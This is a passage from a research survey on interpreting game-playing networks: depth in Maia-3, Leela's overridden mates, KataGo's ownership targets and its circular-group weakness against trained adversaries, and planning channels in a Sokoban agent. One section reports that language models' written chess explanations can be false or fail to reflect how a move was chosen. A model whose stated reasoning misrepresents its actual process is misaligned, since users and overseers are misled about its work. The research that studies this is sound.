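Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can change the skill it imitates without changing any weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used the 23-million-parameter version, which has 16 attention heads in each of eight layers. At 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed each head in turn and measured how much the raw score of a given move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

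depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect,

where "effect" is the size of the change and the sum covers all 128 heads.

Litman first examined forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the depth by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Other moves also shifted, but less. Those that lose a piece shifted by 0.21 to 0.32 layers even though they became less likely at higher ratings, so growing confidence in a move cannot explain the change.

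The average depth can increase without the early layers doing less. If a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 has an effect of 0.2, their average depth, weighted by effect, is 2.75. If the second effect grows to 0.8, the average becomes 3.71, although the first head contributes as much as before. Similarly, Litman found that one head in layer 2 contributed roughly the same amount to forks at every rating, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks. One of the deeper heads attends along knight moves, often from a valuable piece to a square where a knight could fork it.

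An explanation of Maia-3's knight forks at a rating of 700 would therefore miss much of what matters at 2500. Puzzles with mate in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts, so the extra depth is not evidence that the model looks further ahead. The method also covers only attention heads, so it would miss any change in the MLPs.

### Winning moves that the last layer drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified thousands of positions where Leela finds a mate in two but does not play it. They applied the logit lens to the same network that Jenner and colleagues used. This technique feeds a middle layer's activations straight to the output to see what the network would have played at that point. The policy reads all 64 tokens, so every layer produces a complete set of move probabilities. To adapt the technique to Leela's design,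 the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept their normalisation steps.

The moves obtained in this way are meaningful. Playing strength rises from 351 Elo at the input to 1,670 after the next-to-last layer and 2,268 at the final output. But in many puzzles a middle layer ranks the winning move first and the final output does not. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles where, once the first move had been made, the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability over 50%.

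About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68% of them, the network plays a quiet move instead. But in 97% of cases, its value output is higher for the position after the correct move than after the move its policy chose.

The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's end square still mattered in the middle layers, L12H12 still carried information back from it, and a probe could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the network lost it in the final MLP, which is all that comes after that layer.

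To find out what the late layers preferred, they turned to the hand-written terms of Stockfish 8. For a term c, such as king safety, they calculated the average change that a layer's move probabilities would produce:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position now)],

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Late layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

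Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations after the next-to-last layer in a direction that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choices. With this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random shifts of the same size helped far less. The researchers conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides solutions found by look-ahead.

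The steering experiment supports that conclusion but does not prove it for each puzzle. With the same shift, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the shift does more than restore lost answers. It also makes the network play more boldly, which helps on puzzles. The shift recovered a larger share, 62%, of the forgotten puzzles in that set, as one would expect if the network had solved many of them and then overridden the answer. The link between look-ahead and the lost answers is also partial. Among puzzles that showed clear signs of look-ahead and still had the correct move ranked first at the next-to-last layer, cutting the one weight in L12H12 removed that move from first place 30% of the time. In the rest, the correct move may depend on other routes or on simpler rules of thumb.

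The training objective does not cause this forgetting. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move, so the network would have learned to play that move if the position had appeared in training. The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it leads to the wrong move. During normal play, search can still find the correct move, but it takes longer than it would with the policy from the previous layer.

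Jenner and colleagues had identified a real algorithm, but it was not enough to predict the network's move in these cases. They could not have seen this in their own puzzles, because they had kept only the ones that Leela solved. Predicting behaviour from a circuit also requires knowing what later layers do with its result, and testing positions where the output is wrong. A wrong move does not prove that the network failed to find the right one. The missed mate that Lin and colleagues describe may be a similar case in a different network, since defence seems to have outweighed an immediate win there too.

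### Chess models that explain themselves in words

None of these methods explains a move to a chess player in plain language. Language models can, but a model's explanation may not match how it chose the move.

The strongest attempt so far is *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), which connects a small language model to a Leela network so that the language model can draw on the tokens for all 64 squares while it writes. The researchers first trained the model to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square. They then repeatedly had it analyse the positions after its candidate moves, combined those analyses into one explanation, and trained it on the result. The finished system, QUEEN, has an estimated rating of 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on the website Lichess. Replacing Leela with a written list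 of the pieces cut an early version's rating from 1782 to 514.

QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored QUEEN's use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5 and its own at 3.61. The size of the gap is uncertain because the judge was rating itself, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN can invent tactical patterns and that its training may pass them on.

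There is good evidence that QUEEN does not simply copy Leela's move and then justify it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from Leela's 54% of the time. This does not show that the stated reasons led to the choice, since QUEEN could also pick its own move first and justify it afterwards.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested how much the wording of an explanation has to do with the move. GPT-4.1 mini chose moves in endgame puzzles and explained them. Two other models then tried to work out which move it had chosen, with these success rates on 50 puzzles:

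| Information given | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation, with moves masked | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The explanations hardly helped the two readers once the moves were hidden. An explanation that fitted one move and not the alternatives should have helped more, although the readers were weak. More than half the time, they named no move at all when given masked explanations, and a strong human player might have got more from the same text. GPT-4.1 mini is also an old model that rarely found the right move, so the result may not hold for current models.

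Text can still influence a move without being a sound reason for it. When Parfenova gave a model an explanation from a different puzzle, the model usually ranked the correct move lower. With brief explanations, the correct move was among its top three in 26% of puzzles instead of 42%.

A language model can play well while describing the board wrongly. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from noughts and crosses, a simpler game than chess. The board had one O and six empty squares. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned two Os and one empty square, but it chose an optimal move. It is very unlikely to have found that move by reasoning correctly from the board it described.

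Training gives one reason to expect such mismatches. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, points out that the reinforcement learning for C1-4B, a chess model that reasons in words, rewarded only the final move. A correct move earned the reward even if the reasoning was false. Tang also trained a much smaller model on positions and best moves, without explanations. It found the first move in 70% of puzzles, compared with a reported 54% for C1-4B on a different sample of the same puzzle types. Good puzzle results are therefore weak evidence that a model's written reasoning helps it choose moves.

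Researchers have begun to check a model's stated reasoning as well as its move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) extracts every piece and move that a model mentions and uses a chess program to count the false ones. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) makes reasoning quality part of the training. Both approaches could make explanations more accurate, which would by itself help chess students. But a true statement about the board may not be the reason the model chose the move. To test that, a researcher would have to change the stated reason and see whether the move changes too. Jenner and colleagues ran a similar test when they cut a single attention weight.

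## KataGo: extra training targets and blind spots in Go

Chessformer's architecture encodes assumptions about the board. In the Go program KataGo, an important assumption is in the training targets. Its network learns to predict who will win, the final score, and which player will own each point of the board. David Wu, who wrote the program, added the score and ownership targets to speed up training. They also gave players a map of what the network expects, so a change made for performance produced an explanation as a by-product.

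In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. At the end, the players count the points they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second.

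### One result or 361 labels

In AlphaZero's training method, the value output learns only from the results of games, so one win or loss has to serve as the label for every position in a game. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that the result follows from finer quantities. The winner depends on the score, and the score depends on who owns each point. He therefore trained the network to predict those as well. For a board b points wide, the ownership targets add this term to the loss:

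−(1.5/b²) Σₗ Σₚ o(l, p) log ô(l, p).

Here o(l, p) is 1 if player p owns point l at the end of the game, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it, and ô is the network's prediction. Dividing by b² turns the sum over points into an average. The loss for the game's result has the same factor of 1.5, so the whole ownership map carries about as much weight in training as the result.

Suppose Black loses a game because of one corner of 40 points. The network had given Black a 90% chance of owning each of them, and had given the correct owner a 95% chance on each of the other 321 points. The loss on a point is −ln of the probability given to its actual owner, which is 2.30 in the corner and 0.05 elsewhere. The corner therefore produces about 85% of the ownership loss, and training mostly corrects whatever led to the misjudgement there. Training on the result alone would signal that the network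 had been too optimistic about Black, but not which part of the board it had misjudged.

Neighbouring points usually have the same owner, so the 361 ownership labels contain far less than 361 times the information in the game's result. They help because they show where on the board the network's prediction was wrong. Wu suggests more generally that when a target is a sum or a logical combination of smaller events, predicting those events too is likely to help.

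Two more terms train the network to predict the score. One rewards it for giving a high probability to the exact score, and the other penalises it for being far off. If Black wins by 5.5 points, a network that puts all its probability on 30.5 gets 25 times the distance penalty of one that puts it all on 6.5. KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's next move, but it never uses this prediction during play.

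### How much faster the network learned

Wu tested each addition by leaving it out of a training run of about two days, long enough to reach roughly the strength of a human professional. The last column shows how much more training each run needed than the full version to reach the same rating.

| Left out | Elo | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1329 | 1.00× |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65× |
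| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and small optimisations | 1168 | 1.55× |
| Varying the amount of search between moves | 1242 | 1.37× |
| Opponent's next move as a target | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration, with its traces removed from the policy target | 1276 | 1.25× |

The ownership and score targets made the largest difference, 190 Elo points, and they still helped at the end of the runs, when the network already judged positions well. Wu removed them together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. He calls the factors approximate, and they come from short runs.

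A local fight in Go can depend on threats in the opposite corner, but convolutions need 18 layers to carry information across the board. KataGo uses global pooling to make up for this. At two or three places in the network, it computes the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board and uses them to adjust the other channels at every point. This gives each point a summary of the board, but the summary doesn't show how distant stones connect.

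Multiplied together, the factors come to about 9. KataGo's total reduction in computation was larger. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero's method, with about one fiftieth of the computation. Wu thinks that the short runs understate the gains and that differences in infrastructure explain some of the remaining gap. Even with the additions, KataGo still started from random play and did not depend on human games.

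### What the ownership map tells a player

Analysis programs display KataGo's ownership predictions on top of the board. Each point has a value from 1 (the player to move will certainly own it) to −1 (the opponent certainly will). The values add up to the expected margin before White's bonus. If a move changes ten points from 0.9 to −0.9, the player has lost about 18 points, and the display shows where. A drop in win probability from 60% to 20% would not show which group is in trouble.

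Researchers can also use the ownership maps to measure how much tension there is on the board. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) does this by adding extra moves to a position and recording how the predicted ownership changes. The results were stable across different amounts of search, apart from small fluctuations at the lowest setting.

But the ownership map does not explain why the network predicts that a group will die. The group may be short of liberties or lack a second eye, and the player has to work that out by reading ahead. KataGo computes the map and the win probability from the same final features but with separate weights, so the map is not exactly the reason for the win probability, and the two are not guaranteed to agree. Because they share those features, a mistake about a group can also affect both, in which case the map will show a confident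 prediction that matches the wrong evaluation.

### The circular-group weakness

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a blind spot in KataGo by training a program solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs can beat the program.

In the attack described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then encircles the loop formed by KataGo's stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save these stones but keeps rating them as safe with high confidence until the attacker captures them. More search did not reliably help. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the attack can succeed even when KataGo uses ten million visits, or search steps,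 per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

### Did convolution cause it?

Wu proposed a cause in 2023, in the discussion under the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Since convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, a natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from one stone to the next, adding each stone's own liberties. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a loop the same liberties can arrive from both directions.

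A loop of 30 stones might have six liberties, none of them next to the stone where the counts meet. After 29 layers, the messages from each side have passed through all the other stones, so each carries a count of six. The two counts add up to 12, and the total would keep growing if the messages went round again. A group close to capture would then look safe. To avoid this, the network would need more capacity to keep track of which liberties it had already counted.

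Wu's evidence was that editing the position to break the loop removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group stays surrounded. He estimated that large, vulnerable loops occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple count is almost always right and training does little to teach the network a better one. As with the rules about A, B and C, two rules fit nearly all the data, and the network's biases favour the easier one. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and the rarity of these loops were together the main cause of the misjudgement. He did not know whether a transformer would do better.

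In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a Go network with a vision transformer instead of convolutions, using only its own self-play games. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move. With twice that many visits, it still lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. The weakness therefore does not require convolutions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about loops. This is compatible with the part of Wu's explanation about rare data. They also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness.

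Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks trained on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one with a transformer block after every two or three convolutional blocks. Starting from positions that already contained a loop, the original attacker beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. The mixed network was also the stronger player. However, Ju and colleagues did not test it against a new attacker trained to beat it, and the results of Tseng and colleagues show that this test is important.

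Ju and colleagues also used ownership predictions to measure how badly the networks misjudged circular groups. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, on a scale where 4 means complete confidence in the wrong owner. The mixed network was much less wrong, but it had not learned to judge loops reliably, since always predicting "undecided" would score 1. They present attention maps that highlight living stones across the board as a further improvement in explainability, but these are selected examples.

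### Repairs that new attacks overcame

Tseng and colleagues also tested two defences that kept KataGo's convolutional architecture. The first was already part of KataGo's own training, which had begun starting a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with circular groups. For the second, the researchers alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Both defences worked well against the attackers used in training, so the researchers trained new ones.

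| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Circular | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Circular, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Circular, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Circular, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
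| Vision transformer | Circular | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more, and attackers needed more computation to find a successful attack. But most of the successful attacks used variations of the same loop, differing in size or in the group inside. A person who understands the trick can handle them all about equally well. The network seems to have learned many particular loops without learning the general rule. The "gift" attack exploits a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position.

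In a later Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that the added examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but that the problem is fundamentally unsolved. He is also more cautious about the cause than in 2023. Besides rare data, he mentions another possible cause, a rule of thumb for recognising false eyes, which are eyes the opponent can force a player to fill. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for loops, where two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive.

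KataGo has since adopted transformers too. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It reports no tests on circular groups, and the earlier experiments give little reason to assume that the new architecture removes the weakness.

### Explaining an evaluation through shapes

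The ownership map leaves open which stones led the network to its judgement. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to answer this for KataGo's value output. They chose ten stones in a position, five of each colour, and left the rest of the board unchanged. They then ran the network on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards that result from keeping some of the ten and removing the others. For each set S of stones, they calculated

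I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where v(T) is the log odds of a White win when only the stones in T remain out of the ten. Suppose v is 0 with neither of two stones, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 1.1 with both. The pair then has an effect of 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.6 beyond what the stones contribute separately. Zhou and colleagues call this an AND pattern. They added OR patterns, which take effect if any stone in the set is present, and adjusted the method to favour a few simple patterns over many complicated ones.

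To check faithfulness, the researchers added up the effects of the patterns present on each of the 1,024 boards and compared the total with the network's output. The two matched closely, but the sum includes every pattern, however weak, so the match is almost guaranteed by construction. More than 90% of the patterns had only small effects, which is better evidence that a shorter explanation might be enough. Even so, explaining just ten stones in a typical position took 100 to 250 patterns. Many of the boards would also never occur in a real game, so the network's outputs on them may reveal little about how it judges normal positions.

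Zhou and colleagues then looked for combinations of stones that recurred in many patterns, and asked professional players to interpret them. Some made sense, such as a white stone that lowered White's advantage because it wasted a move. The players could not explain others. In one position, three stones together favoured White by 1.00, but replacing one of them with another stone gave a combination that favoured Black by 1.15. The study did not test whether anyone played better after seeing the patterns.

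Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, prioritize usefulness to players over faithfulness to the network. Language models write motifs, such as "the opponent's pieces are tied to defending", as short programs that return true or false for a position. A motif's score depends on how well it separates good from bad positions that the model has not seen. In chess, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when it invented motifs for each position, and 29.6% when it chose from a set it had developed and tested on 200,000 other positions. The method also found useful motifs in Go. Press and Golubev state that the score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning, so a high-scoring motif could teach a player something about Go without revealing how KataGo misjudges a loop.

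## A Sokoban agent whose plans can be read from its memory

KataGo's ownership map shows what its network predicts, but not how the network arrives at that prediction. Researchers have come closer to explaining both for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. Pushing one box onto its target too early can also block the way for another. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that no known method solves every level quickly as boards grow. A player who considers only the next push will often get stuck, so researchers use the game to test whether a program can plan.

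### A memory shaped like the board

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. Their agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a network that carries a memory from one step to the next and uses learned gates to control what enters and leaves it. A ConvLSTM does this with convolutions, so its memory keeps the shape of the board. The best-known version, DRC(3,3), chooses a move as follows:

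1. Convolutional layers encode the current board.
2. Three ConvLSTM layers process the result. Each has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square.
3. The network runs these three layers three times in all, feeding the last layer's output back into the first, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence.
4. A small fully connected network turns the final grids into a policy and a value.

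The memory then carries over to the next move. As in KataGo, pooling gives every square a summary of the whole board. The agent learns by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for each step. No part of the design simulates the effects of moves or searches through possible moves.

Guez and colleagues compared this agent with others on levels with four boxes, including three whose architecture imitates a planning method:

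| Architecture | Main assumption | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Board-shaped memory, repeated passes | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many convolutional layers | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | Convolutional layers | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulation of future moves | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM, three layers run three times | Memory without a board layout | 5% | 74% |
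| ATreeC | Network shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Dynamic programming over the grid | 12% | 56% |

The flat LSTM is the closest test of whether the board-shaped memory helps, because it has the same number of layers and passes. It scores much lower, which suggests that the layout matters a great deal for performance, although the flat LSTM also lacks the convolutions' shared weights.

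The built-in planning methods did badly in Sokoban, but VIN did well at finding paths through simple grids of obstacles, the kind of problem it was designed for. After a million steps, VIN solved 80% of the grids and the DRC solved 30%. After ten million, the DRC was slightly ahead, at 99% to 97%. So a narrow assumption that suited the task helped most early in training.

### Time to think

More computation should help an agent that plans. Guez and colleagues tested this by adding thinking steps at the start of a level, during which the agent stayed still while its network kept running. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on a DRC(3,3) they had trained for two billion steps. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. On the levels it solved only with the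 extra time, the agent without that time pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Guez and colleagues found no such gain for a fully connected LSTM.

The agent also sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Giving the agent six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained it with an option to wait at a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced many of the circles with waiting. Both results suggest that most of the circles serve to gain computing time.

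### Channels that mark future pushes

The thinking-time results show that the agent behaves as if it plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the plan itself in the same trained network. They inspected all 96 memory channels and sorted them by what their activations mark:

| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
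| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in that direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned movement in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

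The first three groups make up the 59 "path channels". Some have reversed signs, and many are offset by a square or two from the matching place on the board, so the researchers had to correct for this before reading them. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others those 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

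The convolutions between these channels build the plan. Let R(x, y) be the activation for "push right from column x, row y", and D(x, y) the same for "push down", with rows numbered from the bottom. Without the gates and with only the main terms, one update of R is roughly

new R(x, y) = aR(x, y) + fR(x − 1, y) + bR(x + 1, y) + tD(x, y + 1) − sD(x, y) + input(x, y).

The term with f extends a path forward, since a box pushed right from x − 1 arrives at x and can continue. The term with b extends a path backward from the target. The term with t lets a downward path turn right, but it is weaker than the terms for straight lines, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. The term with s makes different directions compete for the same square. The input from the board is negative at obstacles.

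### A plan on a small grid

Suppose a box stands on b3, its target is d1, and there is a wall on d2:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | agent | | | |
| 3 | | box | | |
| 2 | | | | wall |
| 1 | | | | target |

The box could go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The wall rules out the second route. In outline, the network would find this out in four stages, which overlap in practice:

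1. **Start.** The encoded board activates "down" and "right" on b3, where the box is, and "right" on c1, because a push from there would reach the target.
2. **Extend.** "Down" spreads forward from b3 to b2, and "right" spreads backward from c1 to b1. A push down from b2 lands on b1, so the two paths now meet. Meanwhile the other route grows from b3 through c3 to d3, where it turns down.
3. **Prune.** A push down from d3 would drive the box into the wall. The negative activation at d2 spreads back along the route and weakens it at d3, then c3, then b3.
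4. **Choose.** "Down" and "right" compete on b3. Suppose they start at 0.9 and 0.6, and that each pass subtracts half of the rival's value, with a minimum of zero. After one pass they are at 0.60 and 0.15, and after two at 0.525 and 0. (These numbers are invented, and in the real network the winning direction also reinforces itself.)

Four active squares remain, and together they are the plan:

| | a | b | c | d |
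|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | ↓ | | |
| 2 | | ↓ | | wall |
| 1 | | → | → | target |

The agent-movement channels copy this path, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand, and add the walking between pushes. Here the agent must reach b4 for the first push and later walk round to a1. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square.

### Wiping and editing the memory

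To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the information that chosen channels had carried over from earlier computation, including any stored plans. The network could still recompute these channels from the visible board. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Part of this difference could come from wiping more channels, so the researchers also wiped random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore carry most of the long-term plan, though the others contribute something.

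They also edited channels directly at 10,000 moments in play to change the agent's next action. Edits to the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of trials, and edits to the agent-movement channels in 53.2%. The lower figure is partly due to the test, since the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. A trial counted as a success if any alternative direction worked, so a researcher could not necessarily impose a particular push 86.3% of the time.

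Other experiments tested how the network builds a plan. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections through which "down" and "right" compete left both routes active. In another level, the researchers made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a path through the wall. They made similar edits in 512 levels, at points where a plan was about to fade next to a negative square. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

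The account also predicted that the network could mistakenly choose a longer route. None of the activations encodes the length of a path, so a short route should win only because it usually connects first. The researchers placed two unfinished routes in the memory, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

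The explanation is incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and the researchers cannot say how the agent decides when to switch boxes or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan. The neat extension pattern comes from averaging many kernels, and most of the individual kernels they show deviate from it. The researchers did find path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random seeds, and most of these networks also showed competition between directions.

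### From 10×10 to 40×40

Taufeeque and colleagues then used their account to fix a failure. The agent, trained only on 10×10 boards, could solve a 20×20 level in which the first path it tries leads to a dead end, but it failed on 30×30 and 40×40 versions. It failed because activations in the path channels faded as the path grew longer, so the two ends of the path never met. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the memory by a constant made the activations last longer, and the agent solved the 40×40 level without retraining.

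The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but in the appendix's detailed account, 1.2 solved the level, while a network scaled by 1.4 kept looping, unable to abandon a bad path. Scaling every weight in the network, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The repair also needed a new output stage, because the original accepts only 10×10 boards. The researchers used a small probe from their 2024 study. On medium levels, the probe chose the same move as the original stage about 78% of the time.

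The researchers found the cause of a failure and fixed it, which is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the channels. But the evidence comes from a few levels they built themselves, and the scaled network still fails on much larger levels.

### What the channels add to earlier probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had already used probes to decode plans from another DRC(3,3). For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at that square. Adding the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network stores most of this information at the square it describes.

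Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plans as arrows on the board and saw paths growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. They also added the probes' directions to the agent's memory to try to make it walk the longer of two routes in 200 handmade levels. In another 200, they used the same method to try to make it push a box along the longer of two routes. Adding the directions at the last layer worked in 98.8% of the first set of levels and 80.6% of the second. Random directions worked in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

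On standard levels, the path channels give only slightly better control over boxes than probes do. By the same lenient measure, the channels redirected boxes in 86.3% of trials, compared with 82.5% for probes in the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, and the margins of error overlap. When the probe edits had to produce one particular direction, they worked in 49.3% of trials. The improvement was larger for the agent's own movements, from 20.7% with probes to 53.2% with the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' weaker results to their use of channels that only correlate with the plan.

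The main advance is that single channels made the weights between them readable. In 2024 the team found no sign that the network held competing plans at once or had a mechanism to choose between them, and it concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in that sense. The kernels later showed both the competing plans and the mechanism. Work on look-ahead in chess networks has established that particular future moves influence the present one, but it has not explained in as much detail how a network builds a whole plan.

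In the 2024 study, sparse autoencoder features for the agent's next move scored on average 5.9 points lower than single channels on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. At least for planned moves, the channels were already good units for interpreting this network.

### Whether the memory's shape made the agent readable

Convolution makes part of the reading easier because it applies the same weights at every square, so a channel that marks "push right" on b1 does much the same on c1. On a 10×10 board, researchers therefore have to label 96 channels instead of 9,600 separate numbers. The kernel between two channels also has only nine weights, which a person can take in at a glance. But the design doesn't force channels to represent pushes, and researchers had to discover that many of them do.

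A network does not need memory to have a readable plan. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet, which carries no memory from one move to the next, and found the same information at the matching squares in its layers. The box plan became clearer up to about the tenth layer and the agent's own route up to about the sixteenth, and edits could steer both. The 2024 study also trained a ResNet, and a probe on all its layers predicted box movements with an F1 score of 84.5, close to the 86.4 for the DRC on harder levels. That ResNet solved only 59.4% of medium levels, compared with the DRC's 76.6%, so its plans were less often right.

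Since the ResNets' layers are also shaped like the board, these results leave open how much the layout matters. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which describes the work that led to the Sokoban research, also reports a readable method, but again in a convolutional network. A board-shaped memory does not guarantee a clear plan, even in a game on a grid. When Bush and colleagues tried a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which ghosts chase the agent through a maze, they found little trace of its complete future route. Probes that read a single square could predict whether the agent would visit it in the next 16 steps, but probes that also had to predict the direction of travel worked much better when they read the eight surrounding squares as well. The researchers could not tell whether the network spreads the direction over neighbouring squares or stores only the visits.

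None of these studies examines the internals of an agent without board-shaped layers, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer or a flat LSTM might learn a different algorithm. Successful probes on such an agent would not prove that it stores a plan. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) point out in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a network's internal state can help predict its actions either because it stores a plan or because it represents the board in a form that is easier to learn from. A proper comparison would repeat the wiping, the edits and the analysis of weights on a flat-memory agent that plays about as well as the DRC. The flat LSTM of Guez and colleagues solved only 74% of levels, so if its plans were harder to read, that might be simply because it plans less.

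## Game agents built from named objects, concepts and rules

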